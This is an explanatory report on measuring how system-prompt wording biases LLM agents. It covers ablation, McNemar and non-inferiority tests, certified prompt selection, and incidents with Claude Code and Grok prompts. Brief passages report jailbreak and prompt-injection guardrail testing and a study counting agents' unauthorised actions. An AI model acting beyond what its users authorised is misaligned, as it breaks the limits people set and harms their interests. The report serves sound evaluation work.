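Here μ is the typical log-odds of failure under the original wording, α_w is the shift caused by wording w, β_t is the difficulty of claim t, and γ_wt is the extra effect of wording w on claim t. The model treats the 40 claims as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much β and γ vary around zero. If failures on single claims differ between wordings by more than run-to-run noise would produce, the model attributes the excess to γ.

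Suppose the estimate of α for the fourth wording is 0.7, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.2, and the estimated standard deviation of γ is 0.4. On a typical claim, the wording roughly doubles the odds of a failure, since e^0.7 is about 2. The change in log-odds from the original wording involves two γ terms, so its standard deviation across claims is 0.4 × √2, or about 0.6. The wording would therefore reduce failures on roughly one claim in nine. If α were near 0 and the standard deviation of γ were large, the wording would help on some claims and hurt on others, with little change overall.

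In that case, the shop would need to look at each kind of claim separately. *CASPER* (2026) follows Ma and colleagues, who argue that tests of language models should track groups of related cases, because an overall average is too coarse and a single case too fine. The shop's groups might be claims without a receipt or claims for missing parcels.

### Testing the suspect wording on new claims

The shop picked the fourth wording because it had the most failures, so luck probably contributed to its result. A fair estimate requires claims that played no part in the choice. The shop takes 500 new ones and runs each once under the original wording and once under the suspect wording:

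| | Suspect wording right | Suspect wording wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 434 | 36 |
| Original wrong | 18 | 12 |

The original fails on 30 claims (6.0%) and the suspect wording on 48 (9.6%). McNemar's test uses only the claims on which the two disagree. If the wordings were equally good, these would split about evenly, because noise is as likely to favour one as the other. With 36 claims on one side and 18 on the other, the test gives

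$$\chi^2 = \frac{(36 - 18)^2}{36 + 18} = 6.0$$

A value this large would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. The increase of 3.6 points is a little smaller than the 4 points in the first test, as we would expect when retesting the worst of several wordings. The shop now has good evidence that "Unclear cases are to be escalated" causes extra mistakes on this kind of claim with this model.

McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between the two kinds of disagreement. If the wording had hurt on 60 claims and helped on 60 others, the result would have been zero.

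### Finding which line is responsible

To use these tests, the shop must already suspect a particular line. If it knows only that the whole prompt produces too many mistakes, it can remove one line at a time and rerun the tests, a method called line ablation.

*Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) used structured tests to find a bias caused by wording in Claude Code's system prompt. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and found 22 that could be removed without breaking the tools or the security rules. Mason wrote a request for each of these 22 blocks to test whether the model follows it, then removed the blocks one at a time and ran all 22 requests three times per removal on Claude Haiku 4.5.

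Removing any block of the English prompt lowered the average adherence score, which runs from 0 to 1. Removing the rule against giving time estimates caused the largest drop, 0.14. If that rule affected only its own request, removing it could lower the average over 22 requests by at most 1/22, or about 0.045. Removing it must therefore have changed how the model handled other requests too. With a Spanish translation of the prompt, removing a block usually raised the score. Mason concludes that the instructions support each other in English but compete in Spanish.

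The pattern of signs is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mason compares every removal in a language with the same baseline. If the English baseline were slightly too high by chance and the Spanish one slightly too low, most removals would look harmful in English and helpful in Spanish. Such an error is possible with three runs per request, but it is unlikely to explain a drop as large as 0.14.

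Removing one line at a time can also miss a line's effect when another line does the same job. Suppose the shop's prompt says "Escalate unclear cases" and, further down, "If you are unsure about a claim, pass it to a colleague." Its invented failure rates are:

| | Second line present | Second line removed |
|---|---|---|
| First line present | 6% | 7% |
| First line removed | 6% | 30% |

Removing either line alone changes almost nothing, so the shop might conclude that it needs neither. Removing both adds 24 points, of which only 1 comes from the two separate effects combined and 23 come from the interaction between the lines. Such duplication is common in real prompts. *Arbiter* identifies 13 cases in Claude Code's prompt in which two or three passages state the same constraint in slightly different words.

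A full factorial design finds every interaction by testing all combinations of present and absent lines. Two lines need four prompts, but 22 blocks would need more than four million. Fractional designs test only selected combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four components of a coding agent with 8 of the 16 combinations, chosen so that no interaction between two components can distort the estimate for a single one. However, this design measures those interactions in pairs, so if a pair shows a large effect, the developer has to run more combinations to find out which interaction is responsible.

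Mason used a similar shortcut, a set of prompts in which every pair of blocks is missing together at least once. Mason then rewrote three of the Spanish blocks from commands into statements of fact. For example, an instruction to use a tool very frequently became "frequency of use: very high". The average effect of removing a pair changed from +0.010 to −0.055, and blocks that Mason hadn't rewritten were affected too. So the phrasing of one block may influence how well a model follows another, which testing each block alone would not reveal.

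### What reading a prompt can catch

A reviewer can find some prompt defects by reading the text, before anyone runs the agent. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these defects into six categories: specification and intent, input and content, structure and formatting, context and memory, performance, and maintainability. The first category is the most relevant to wording and includes ambiguous instructions, missing constraints and conflicting instructions. A reviewer can use the taxonomy as a checklist, but Tian and colleagues built it from research papers and vendors' guidelines, so it doesn't show how common or harmful each defect is.

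Conflicts between instructions are the easiest wording problems to find. *Arbiter* lists 21 problems in Claude Code's prompt, and 20 of them can be found by comparing what each block covers and whether it commands or forbids something. Four are direct contradictions. For example, one part of the prompt requires the agent to always use its to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving code forbid it.

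A contradiction in a prompt doesn't always cause a mistake. Mason's ablation study included a request that tests this conflict. With the full English prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 got a perfect score on it and Gemini 2.0 Flash got zero. A reviewer could have found the conflict by reading the prompt, but only a test could show which model would get the request wrong.

*AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) checks both the system prompt and what happens when the agent runs. Four of its 15 tools examine only the prompt, looking for contradictions, examples that don't match the instructions, unusual cases that the prompt doesn't cover, and gaps in the examples. Seven others compare the prompt with the agent's inputs or outputs, and the remaining four examine only the outputs, for example for errors in Python code. On IBM's CUGA agent, the tools had detection rates of 64% to 88%. They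 flagged missing instructions for unusual cases very often in every part of the system, so that warning gives a developer little help in deciding which line to fix.

Their results after fixing the prompts are more useful, because they report how many tasks changed in each direction. The revisions corrected examples that contradicted the guidelines and made the names of variables consistent. On 204 web tasks, the results were:

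| Model | Newly solved | Newly failed | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12 | 4 | 8% |
| Mistral Medium | 8 | 2 | 11% |

The last column shows the result of an exact McNemar's test on their counts. All three models improved, but only GPT-4o's improvement is clearly larger than chance on its own. The researchers changed many things at once, so the counts can't show how much of the gain came from any one wording.

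Reading a prompt is least useful for judging directional wording. "Escalate only truly unclear cases" is grammatical and contradicts nothing. A reviewer might guess that it will reduce escalations, but would have to run the agent to find out by how much. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes using automatic checks to establish whether a prompt states the agent's obligations, such as when to ask for clarification. For the shop, such a check could flag that the prompt never defines "unclear", which would be a good reason to test that line first.

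### Choosing a tool

Of the recent tools, PARSE comes closest to testing directly for directional bias. It generates variants of a prompt with different grammar, typos or dialect, and measures how the whole distribution of answers shifts. In *PARSE*, Lacalamita tested three models on film recommendations and privacy judgements. Typos and dialect shifted all three models towards recommending highly rated, generic films and making more restrictive privacy judgements. Grammatical rewrites, which are the most like a developer's rewording, had minimal effects. Neither task involved an agent taking actions.

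| Tool | What it provides | What the shop would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| PARSE | Variants of a prompt and the direction of the shift in answers | Scoring of tool calls |
| AgentFixer | Warnings about the prompt and about each step of a run | A controlled comparison of wordings |
| AgentAssay | Statistical verdicts on whether a new version is worse | Checks that the variants mean the same |
| Chronicle | Replay of recorded steps | Repeated runs with a real model |
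| ReliabilityBench | Scoring by the final state of the system | Variants of the system prompt |

According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), no comprehensive framework yet manages randomness across an agent's prompts, models, tools, memory and environment. The shop would have to combine parts of several tools.

The shop should also check that its tests work. AgentAssay includes mutation testing, in which the tester plants a fault and checks whether the tests detect it. The shop could plant a line such as "When unsure, pay the claim." If its tests don't detect that, they are unlikely to detect a subtler bias.

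### When the judge is sensitive to wording too

The shop can read the agent's decision from its tool calls. A human or a model usually has to judge other behaviour, such as whether the agent explained a refusal politely, and a model judge has its own prompt, whose wording could also bias it.

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the format of a judge's prompt affects its scores. Their judge, o4-mini, scores an agent's action as 0, 1 or 2 depending on how faithful it is to the information the agent had. They shuffled the sections of the judge's prompt and changed its heading levels, keeping the content the same. Zhang and colleagues consider the judge largely robust, but the two new formats changed 12.5% and 22.5% of its scores on 160 samples.

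Some of those changes may be noise. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 while keeping the original format produced scores that matched 84.9% and 81.9% of the time in two runs. The new formats caused about as much disagreement. Repeating the original prompt at temperature 0 would have shown how much of that disagreement came from the format.

*JudgeSense* compares the effect of rewording a judge's instructions with the effect of repeating them unchanged. On average, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 points more than repetition did when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and by 5.7 points more when they decided whether a statement was true. These averages cover 19 and 24 of the 25 judges, respectively, because the researchers excluded any judge that agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on a task. Grouping the five ratings into high and low reduced the difference for coherence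 to 7.4 points. A judge is therefore likely to be steadier when it only has to answer yes or no.

A noisy judge can also make wording look less important. When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran inside an agent harness instead of directly, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured drop in agreement from rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. The judge was less consistent overall in the harness, so rewording had less agreement to disrupt.

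A judge that makes mistakes reduces the test's sensitivity even if its error rates are the same under every wording. Suppose it misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good runs. A true rise in failures from 5% to 10% would then appear as a rise from 13.5% to 17%. To detect that smaller difference, the shop would need about 1,650 runs per wording, nearly four times as many as it would need using the record of tool calls.

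## What does it prove when a prompt passes its tests?

Passing its tests shows that a prompt's failure rate is probably below some limit. The more tests it passes, the lower the limit, but the limit applies only to tasks and wordings like those the developer sampled. Developers often collect their tests in a validation suite, a fixed set of tasks and wordings with pass criteria that a prompt must meet before release.

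### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the refund shop runs its final prompt once on each of 300 new claims, and the agent handles all of them correctly. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the n claims are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

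The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites the rule from older work in statistics and notes that it requires independent trials.

With 300 claims the limit is about 1%. If the agent handles 10,000 claims a day, that still allows about 100 mistakes a day:

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Mistakes per day this allows |
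|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, but 300 clean runs can't show that. A single failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. This figure comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which many of the formal guarantees below still use.

Running the same claim again adds less evidence than running a new one. Suppose the 300 clean runs came from 30 claims, each run ten times. *ThinkJev* (2026) handles a similar problem by counting each group of related decisions, such as variants of one template, as one. By that count, the shop has a sample of 30, and its limit is 9.5%.

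### What the developer samples sets the scope

The limit applies to whatever the shop drew at random, so tests of similar size can support very different claims:

| What the shop tests, with no failures | What the 95% upper limit applies to |
|---|---|
| One claim, 1,000 times, under one wording | The chance of failing that claim under that wording: 0.3% |
| 1,000 claims, once each, under one wording | The failure rate on such claims under that wording: 0.3% |
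| 20 random paraphrases, each on the whole suite | The share of such paraphrases that would fail the suite: 14% |

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) has the narrowest of these scopes, bounding the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one given prompt. Sampling more responses tightens the bound but doesn't extend it to other prompts.

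Even thousands of runs under one wording are therefore no evidence of how the agent will behave under another, as Llama's insider trading under different firm names showed. The shop may not need to know about other wordings if it deploys exactly the one it tested, but it will once a colleague tidies the sentence.

The 14% in the last row comes from the same formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/20). Reducing it to 1% would take about 300 paraphrases per claim, or about 90,000 runs for the suite's 300 claims.

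A test can use fewer runs by drawing a new paraphrase and a new claim for each one. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate averaged over paraphrases and claims is below 1%. But one paraphrase in a hundred could fail on every claim while the average stayed within that limit, and the single wording the shop deploys could be that paraphrase.

The paraphrases also have to be a random sample from some population. If a language model writes them, the 14% describes paraphrases that this model would write, which may differ from employees' edits. The same problem affects the tasks. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation* (2024) argues that a benchmark average assumes that its prompts represent a target distribution, which is usually not well defined for language models. The shop is better off than most because it can draw claims at random from its own records.

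Even when a test has the right scope, a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. *Lumos* (2025) estimates how often a model responds safely to a request with a jailbreak, which is text designed to bypass the model's safety training. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B, testing 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks established only that the share of safe responses was between 4% and 95%.

### Showing that an edit does no harm

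Developers often want to know whether an edit made the agent worse, which takes many more runs than they might expect. Suppose the agent succeeds on 70% of a set of hard claims, and an edit reduces that to 67%. By the sample-size formula used for comparing two wordings, a two-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.67 \times 0.33}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}750$$

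runs per version. With 200 runs per version, the test would detect the drop only about 9% of the time. A small suite will therefore usually report "no significant difference" after an edit that causes three extra failures per hundred claims.

Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to check that a new treatment isn't much worse than an established one. The tester starts by assuming that the edit does unacceptable harm, and the edit passes only if the data rule that out. For the shop, the test has three steps:

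1. Before running anything, choose a margin, which is the largest rise in the failure rate that the shop would accept. Suppose it is 2 percentage points.
2. Run both versions and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the rise.
3. Accept the edit only if the whole interval is below the margin.

Suppose the shop runs both versions on the same 500 claims. The new version alone fails on 20 of them, and the old version alone fails on 18. If b and c stand for these two counts and N for the number of claims, the estimated rise and its standard error are

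$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{N} = 0.4\%, \qquad SE = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/N}}{N} \approx 1.2\%$$

The interval runs from −2.0 to +2.8 points. The difference is not significant in an ordinary test, but the edit fails the non-inferiority test because a rise of 2.8 points is still plausible. If the shop got the same proportions on 2,000 claims, the upper end would be 1.6 points and the edit would pass.

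Running both versions on the same claims helps because it removes differences in difficulty between one set of claims and another. If D is the share of claims on which the two versions get different results, and d is the true difference in their failure rates, the number of claims needed is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{D - d^2}{d^2}$$

In the example with 70% and 67%, two unrelated sets of results would differ on 43% of claims, and the test would need 3,750 claims, as before. If the versions disagree on only 9% of claims, about 780 claims are enough, which takes 1,560 runs in total instead of 7,500.

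Pairing helps less when the agent's answers are noisy. If the agent is about equally likely to give either answer on a claim, two runs of the same prompt will disagree about half the time, so pairing helps little there. Running each version several times on every claim and comparing the averages reduces this noise.

Small losses can also accumulate. If each edit can add up to 2 points of failures and stay within the margin, ten edits in a row could add nearly 20. The shop can prevent this by comparing each new version with a fixed reference prompt as well as with the previous version. It should also check the main kinds of claim separately, since the average would hide a change like rewording B's.

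### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

Developers usually try several prompts and keep the one with the highest score. On average, that score overstates how well the prompt works, because choosing the highest score favors prompts that got lucky on the tests as well as good ones.

Suppose the shop tests 20 prompts that all have a true pass rate of 80%, each on its own 100 claims. Each score has a standard error of 4 points. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.8 standard errors above the mean, or about 87%. If the shop then runs the winning prompt on 100 fresh claims, its expected score is 80%.

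The remedy is to run a final test on fresh tasks, as the shop did with its suspect wording. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) proves a guarantee for configurations chosen by a search, provided the search and the final test share no data.

In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators split their data into three parts: a handful of items for exploring, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. The network calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best performance out of a model.

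Those percentages are a rule of thumb, and the network notes that the absolute size of a set matters more. If the shop had only 300 claims, the final test would have 60 to 90 of them. Even if the prompt handled all of them correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate would be between 3% and 5%. A developer who needs to rule out rare failures should reserve more claims for the final test.

A developer with no fresh tasks can require stronger evidence instead. If the shop writes its 20 candidate prompts before testing any of them, and tests them all on the same 300 claims, it can divide the 5% risk of error by 20. The upper limit on the failure rate of a prompt with no observed failures then rises from 1% to 2%, but it holds for all 20 prompts at once, including the one the shop chooses. This stops working if someone reads the failures and writes a twenty-first prompt to fix them, because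 the shop would then be testing that prompt on the same claims it used to write it.

### Methods that come with a guarantee

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure for choosing a prompt. The developer supplies a set of candidate prompts, a sample of inputs and a loss, which is a score for how bad each response is. The developer also chooses how to summarise the losses, for example by their mean or by a high percentile, and sets a limit α on the result. The procedure calculates an upper bound for each candidate and keeps those with a bound below α. If R(w) is the summarised loss that wording w would have in deployment, and Ŵ is the set of wordings the procedure keeps, the guarantee is

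$$P\big(R(w) \le \alpha \ \text{ for every } w \in \hat W\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here δ is the chance of error the developer accepts, and the probability is over random draws of the test sample. The guarantee covers every kept prompt at once, so the developer can pick the one that scores best on another measure and the limit still applies. The chosen prompt's score on that measure will still be too high on average, for the reason just described.

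Zollo and colleagues used 3,500 user queries to look for the most helpful of 20 system prompts for a chatbot. They required that, with 95% probability, at least 92.5% of responses score 0.05 or lower for toxicity. The prompt that scored highest for helpfulness broke this limit on new queries, while the most helpful prompt that met the requirement stayed within it.

The two prompts were much alike, and both began "You are a helpful chatbot." The one that broke the limit continued "Your mission is to provide accurate information, share wisdom, and be friendly." The other continued "Your focus is on spreading positivity, sharing knowledge, and being kind." Few developers would have guessed which was safer from reading them. However, the chatbot ran on an old model with 11 billion parameters, so a current model might respond to both the same way.

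The guarantee requires test inputs drawn independently from the distribution the model will face in deployment. Zollo and colleagues relax this requirement for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the right response to each input doesn't. The developer needs scored examples from the old mix and unscored examples from the new one. The method then gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new mix. The refund shop could use it to prepare for January, when a larger share of claims may lack a receipt.

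A test of this extension moved from ordinary queries to deliberately harmful ones. The uncorrected bound on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the true value of 0.00083, so the guarantee failed. The corrected bound, 0.01541, held but was about 19 times the true value.

#### Certifying a prompt while searching for it

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to the system prompts of guardrails, which are models that decide whether to block a message. The developer sets a limit on the share of attacks the guardrail may miss. Among the prompts that provably meet that limit, the method picks the one that lets through the most harmless messages.

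Their simpler procedure writes 20 prompts using training data, then tests them on separate data with the Clopper–Pearson bound. It splits a 10% risk of error equally among the 20 prompts. To certify that a prompt misses at most 10% of attacks, it would need at least 51 test attacks, even if the prompt misses none. A good prompt may therefore fail certification when data is limited. On two test sets for prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions in the text that a model reads), the procedure certified a prompt in 8 of 12 settings and returned nothing in the other four.

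A second procedure rewrites prompts in response to the certification results, which would normally make the test data invalid for certifying them. To prevent this, the procedure limits how much information from each test reaches the search for better prompts. If a prompt's error bound is higher on the training data than on the protected test data, the search receives only the training figure. Otherwise, it receives a rounded figure, and the procedure stops after a limited number of these. This procedure certified a prompt in all 12 settings.

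Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the final test data. Stricter limits had a cost, however. With GPT-5.4 mini as the guardrail and one of the two test sets, the second procedure gave these results:

| Limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed in the final test | Harmless messages let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |

The shop would face a similar trade-off if it set a strict limit on wrongly paid claims, because the agent would probably escalate more claims that it could have paid.

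Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the attacks, the users or the model can invalidate the certificate. The certificate also doesn't cover attackers who keep trying different versions of a message until one gets through. Similarly, *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates a high-confidence upper bound on unsafe output for only one configuration of the model's generation settings.

#### Certifying a whole distribution of prompts

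The methods so far certify particular prompts, but *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) extends the scope to a distribution of system prompts and requests. The method starts with one prompt and explores the responses the model could write, most probable first. It separately adds up the probabilities of completed responses that satisfy a rule, such as not revealing a private email address, and of those that break it. The unexplored responses could satisfy or break the rule, so the first sum is a lower bound on the probability of a safe response, and one minus the second sum is an upper bound. Unlike an estimate from sampled responses, these bounds are certain for that prompt.

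Next, they drew 300 prompts at random for each of three tasks, each pairing a request with a system prompt written to provoke a violation. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was above 10%, and used the Clopper–Pearson method to generalise from each sample of 300 to the whole distribution. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy task were risky for each of the five models tested.

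The method can certify that prompts are risky, but finding few risky prompts would not show that the rest are safe, because the method counts undecided prompts as not risky. In the task on toxic language, it classified 54 of the 300 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 142 as safe, and left 104 undecided.

The shop could in principle use the same design with harmless paraphrases of its own prompt, but the method needs the model's probabilities for every next token, which most commercial providers don't supply in full. The responses in the experiments were also at most 32 tokens long, and the number of possible responses grows so quickly with length that the method would be infeasible for a refund agent's run of many steps.

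#### A certificate for the judge

A developer who uses a model to score an agent's output may also want a guarantee of how well that judge will perform on new examples. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, provide one without setting aside any test data. Their bound combines the judge's error rate on its training examples with the length of the shortest encoding they could find of the changes training made to it. A judge that training changed only slightly has less room to memorise its examples, so its training score is better evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

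The certificate applies to the judge's errors on one agent's outputs. It holds only if the agent's weights, sampling method, system prompt and distribution of incoming requests stay the same. A developer who rewords the agent's system prompt therefore has to recompute the judge's certificate, even though the judge hasn't changed, because the new prompt may lead the agent to produce kinds of output that the judge assesses poorly.

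| Method | What it guarantees with high probability | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Zollo and colleagues | Every prompt it keeps stays within a chosen limit | A changed model, or a new mix of inputs without the correction |
| Jawad and colleagues | The chosen guardrail prompt misses at most a set share of attacks | New kinds of attack, different users or a changed model |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | At least a stated share of a distribution of prompts is risky | Other model weights, another temperature or a different set of prompts |
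| Lamb and colleagues | A judge's error rate on one agent's outputs is below a bound | A change to the agent, its system prompt or the requests it gets |

The experiments behind these methods used single responses and classifications, not agents that take many actions. The first two could still work for the refund agent if the shop counted each complete run as one pass or failure. None of the four methods would show that an untested rewording of the shop's escalation line is safe.

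### What official guidance asks about wording

Official guidance says that a prompt's wording can affect test results, but mostly treats the prompt as a setting to choose and record. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide to automated tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers both language models and agents, and its readers include companies that deploy them.

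*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, explains that the NIST draft names two sources of variation in a score: the random sampling of the model's responses and the choice of test items. The draft adds that an analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format, which "may introduce random or systematic variations". If an evaluator accounts only for the two named sources, the error bars will not include the effect of prompt wording.

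The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further, and recommend running each task several times, rephrasing the instructions without changing their meaning, and reporting how the results change. They base this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which agents often handled a failing tool well but could still go wrong when an instruction was reworded.

In February 2026 NIST published a second document, AI 800-3, on the scope of a test score. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, it separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from a broader measure of accuracy, and the two may differ and need different calculations. For the broader measure, NIST recommends a type of regression similar to the multilevel model that the refund shop used for its five wordings, and demonstrates it on 22 models. If a test included several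 wordings, an evaluator could add wording to such a regression as another source of variation.

In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also asks them to run several trials per item, report uncertainty and, where possible, use power analysis to choose the number of items. The guidance is mainly about measuring what a model *can* do, so the network encourages evaluators to look for a prompt that works well. That is reasonable for measuring capability, but a deployed agent's prompt may be less carefully tuned than the one that produced the score. The guidance does not cover tests of agents, although the network expects many of the practices to apply to them.

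### What the shop can claim

Suppose the shop's final suite has 300 fresh claims, drawn at random from its records, and 20 of them have no receipt. The agent handles every claim correctly in one run each. The shop can make each of these claims with 95% confidence:

- With this exact prompt and model, the agent makes mistakes on less than about 1% of claims like these.
- It makes mistakes on less than about 14% of claims without a receipt.
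- The new prompt adds at most about one mistake per hundred claims compared with the old one, since its own failure rate is below 1%.

The same result doesn't support these claims:

- The agent makes no mistakes.
- Its failure rate is below 1% on every kind of claim.
- A rewording with the same meaning would also pass.
- The chosen prompt is better than the ones the shop rejected, which never ran on these claims.
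- The limit will still hold if the shop's customers or the model change.

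## Why can a tested prompt still fail after release?

A prompt can pass its tests and still fail after release because an edit worsened behavior the tests don't measure. It can also fail because the deployed agent runs on a newer model, handles longer inputs, or behaves differently when its inputs don't look like a test. Gradual releases and limits enforced in code prevent some of the harm. Human review catches fewer errors than expected when the agent always makes errors in the same direction.

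### A length limit that passed weeks of tests

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's system prompt to tell the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same day, tended to write at length. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had tested the new prompt internally for several weeks and found no regressions in its evaluations.

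While investigating user complaints, the engineers ran more line ablations, this time with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

The added limit doesn't mention coding, but it made coding worse as a side effect. Anthropic doesn't explain how, but it says that Opus 4.7's verbosity makes it smarter on hard problems. The text between tool calls also stays in the prompt for later steps, so a model that writes less there may have less to work from.

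Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give the number of runs or a margin of error. A drop of this size can take thousands of runs per version to detect, so the original tests could have missed it even if they covered the right tasks. The 3% may overstate the damage because it is the worst result from several evaluations. However, two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also says the limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing that line alone might not have revealed the problem.

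Two other faults had affected Claude Code in the preceding weeks, and neither involved the wording of the prompt:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
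| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The length limit can't have caused any complaint made before April 16. But the three changes reached different users at different times, so they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

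Anthropic then tightened its controls on prompt changes. It committed to running a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continuing the ablations. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and now tells developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they target. Any change that might make the model less capable also goes through a waiting period, a broader suite and a gradual rollout. More staff will use the exact public version of the product.

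### Two failures of Grok's prompt

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, blamed prompt changes for two public failures in 2025. On May 14, Grok's account on X began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a public statement, xAI said that someone had changed the account's prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on changes to them, and monitor the account around the clock.

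The change to Grok's prompt was an explicit instruction, so the replies that followed aren't evidence that Grok is sensitive to small changes in wording. Better tests wouldn't have prevented them, because the person who made the change skipped the review. Developers also have to control who can edit a live prompt.

The second failure is closer to a wording effect. On July 8, the same account posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. On July 12, xAI attributed the posts to an update in the code around the model, which put outdated code into use for 16 hours. The company said it had run ablations to find the instructions responsible, and named three. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people. The other two told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

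xAI published no failure rates with and without each line, so its statement doesn't establish how much any of them contributed or whether they did harm only together. The explanation is plausible, though, particularly for the instruction about tone. An agent that matches the tone of a friendly post will write a friendly reply, and one that matches the tone of an extremist post may write an extremist one. A test suite made up of ordinary posts would have found nothing wrong with that line.

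### A new model under an old prompt

A tested prompt can fail when the developer switches to a new model, even if the wording stays the same. Suppose the refund shop's old model escalated 60% of borderline claims, and adding "only truly" to the escalation line lowered this to the 40% the shop wanted, a shift of −0.81 in log-odds. If a new model would escalate only 40% of these claims under the original line, the same shift would lower its rate to 23%, which is too low.

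Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares leaked prompts for successive Claude models and finds many corrections of this kind. The prompt for Fable 5.0 strongly discouraged bullet points without giving a reason. Breunig thinks this is partly why the model wrote dense paragraphs of short, clipped points. The prompt for Fable 5.1 relaxes the rule and includes the reason, which is that formatting can feel out of place in a personal conversation. The 5.0 prompt also specified how many tool calls to make, such as one for a single fact and three to five for a medium task. The 5.1 prompt instructs the model to use as many as it needs to answer well.

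Other corrections reappear. Prompts for Opus models have included warnings against words such as "honestly" and "actually", and Fable 5.1's prompt adds a similar warning. According to Breunig, training removes some habits, which makes the matching instructions unnecessary, but some habits later return. An old prompt can therefore correct habits that a new model doesn't have and leave its new habits uncorrected. But the comparison covers only the text of the prompts, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 would have performed worse under Fable 5.0's prompt.

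Measurements of a related change come from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They ran four models in each of three harnesses and counted how often the agent did something its user hadn't authorised. Each harness kept its own system prompt and agent loop, whichever model it ran:

| Model | OpenHands | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
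| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 13% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23% | 26% | 22% |

Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GLM 5.3 doubled the rate in OpenAI's harness but added only 3 points in Anthropic's. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of a new model from its results under someone else's prompt. These models come from different companies, so upgrading to the next version of the same model may have a smaller effect. The harnesses also differ in more than their prompts, and the study doesn't measure the prompt's effect separately.

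### When a long run loses an instruction

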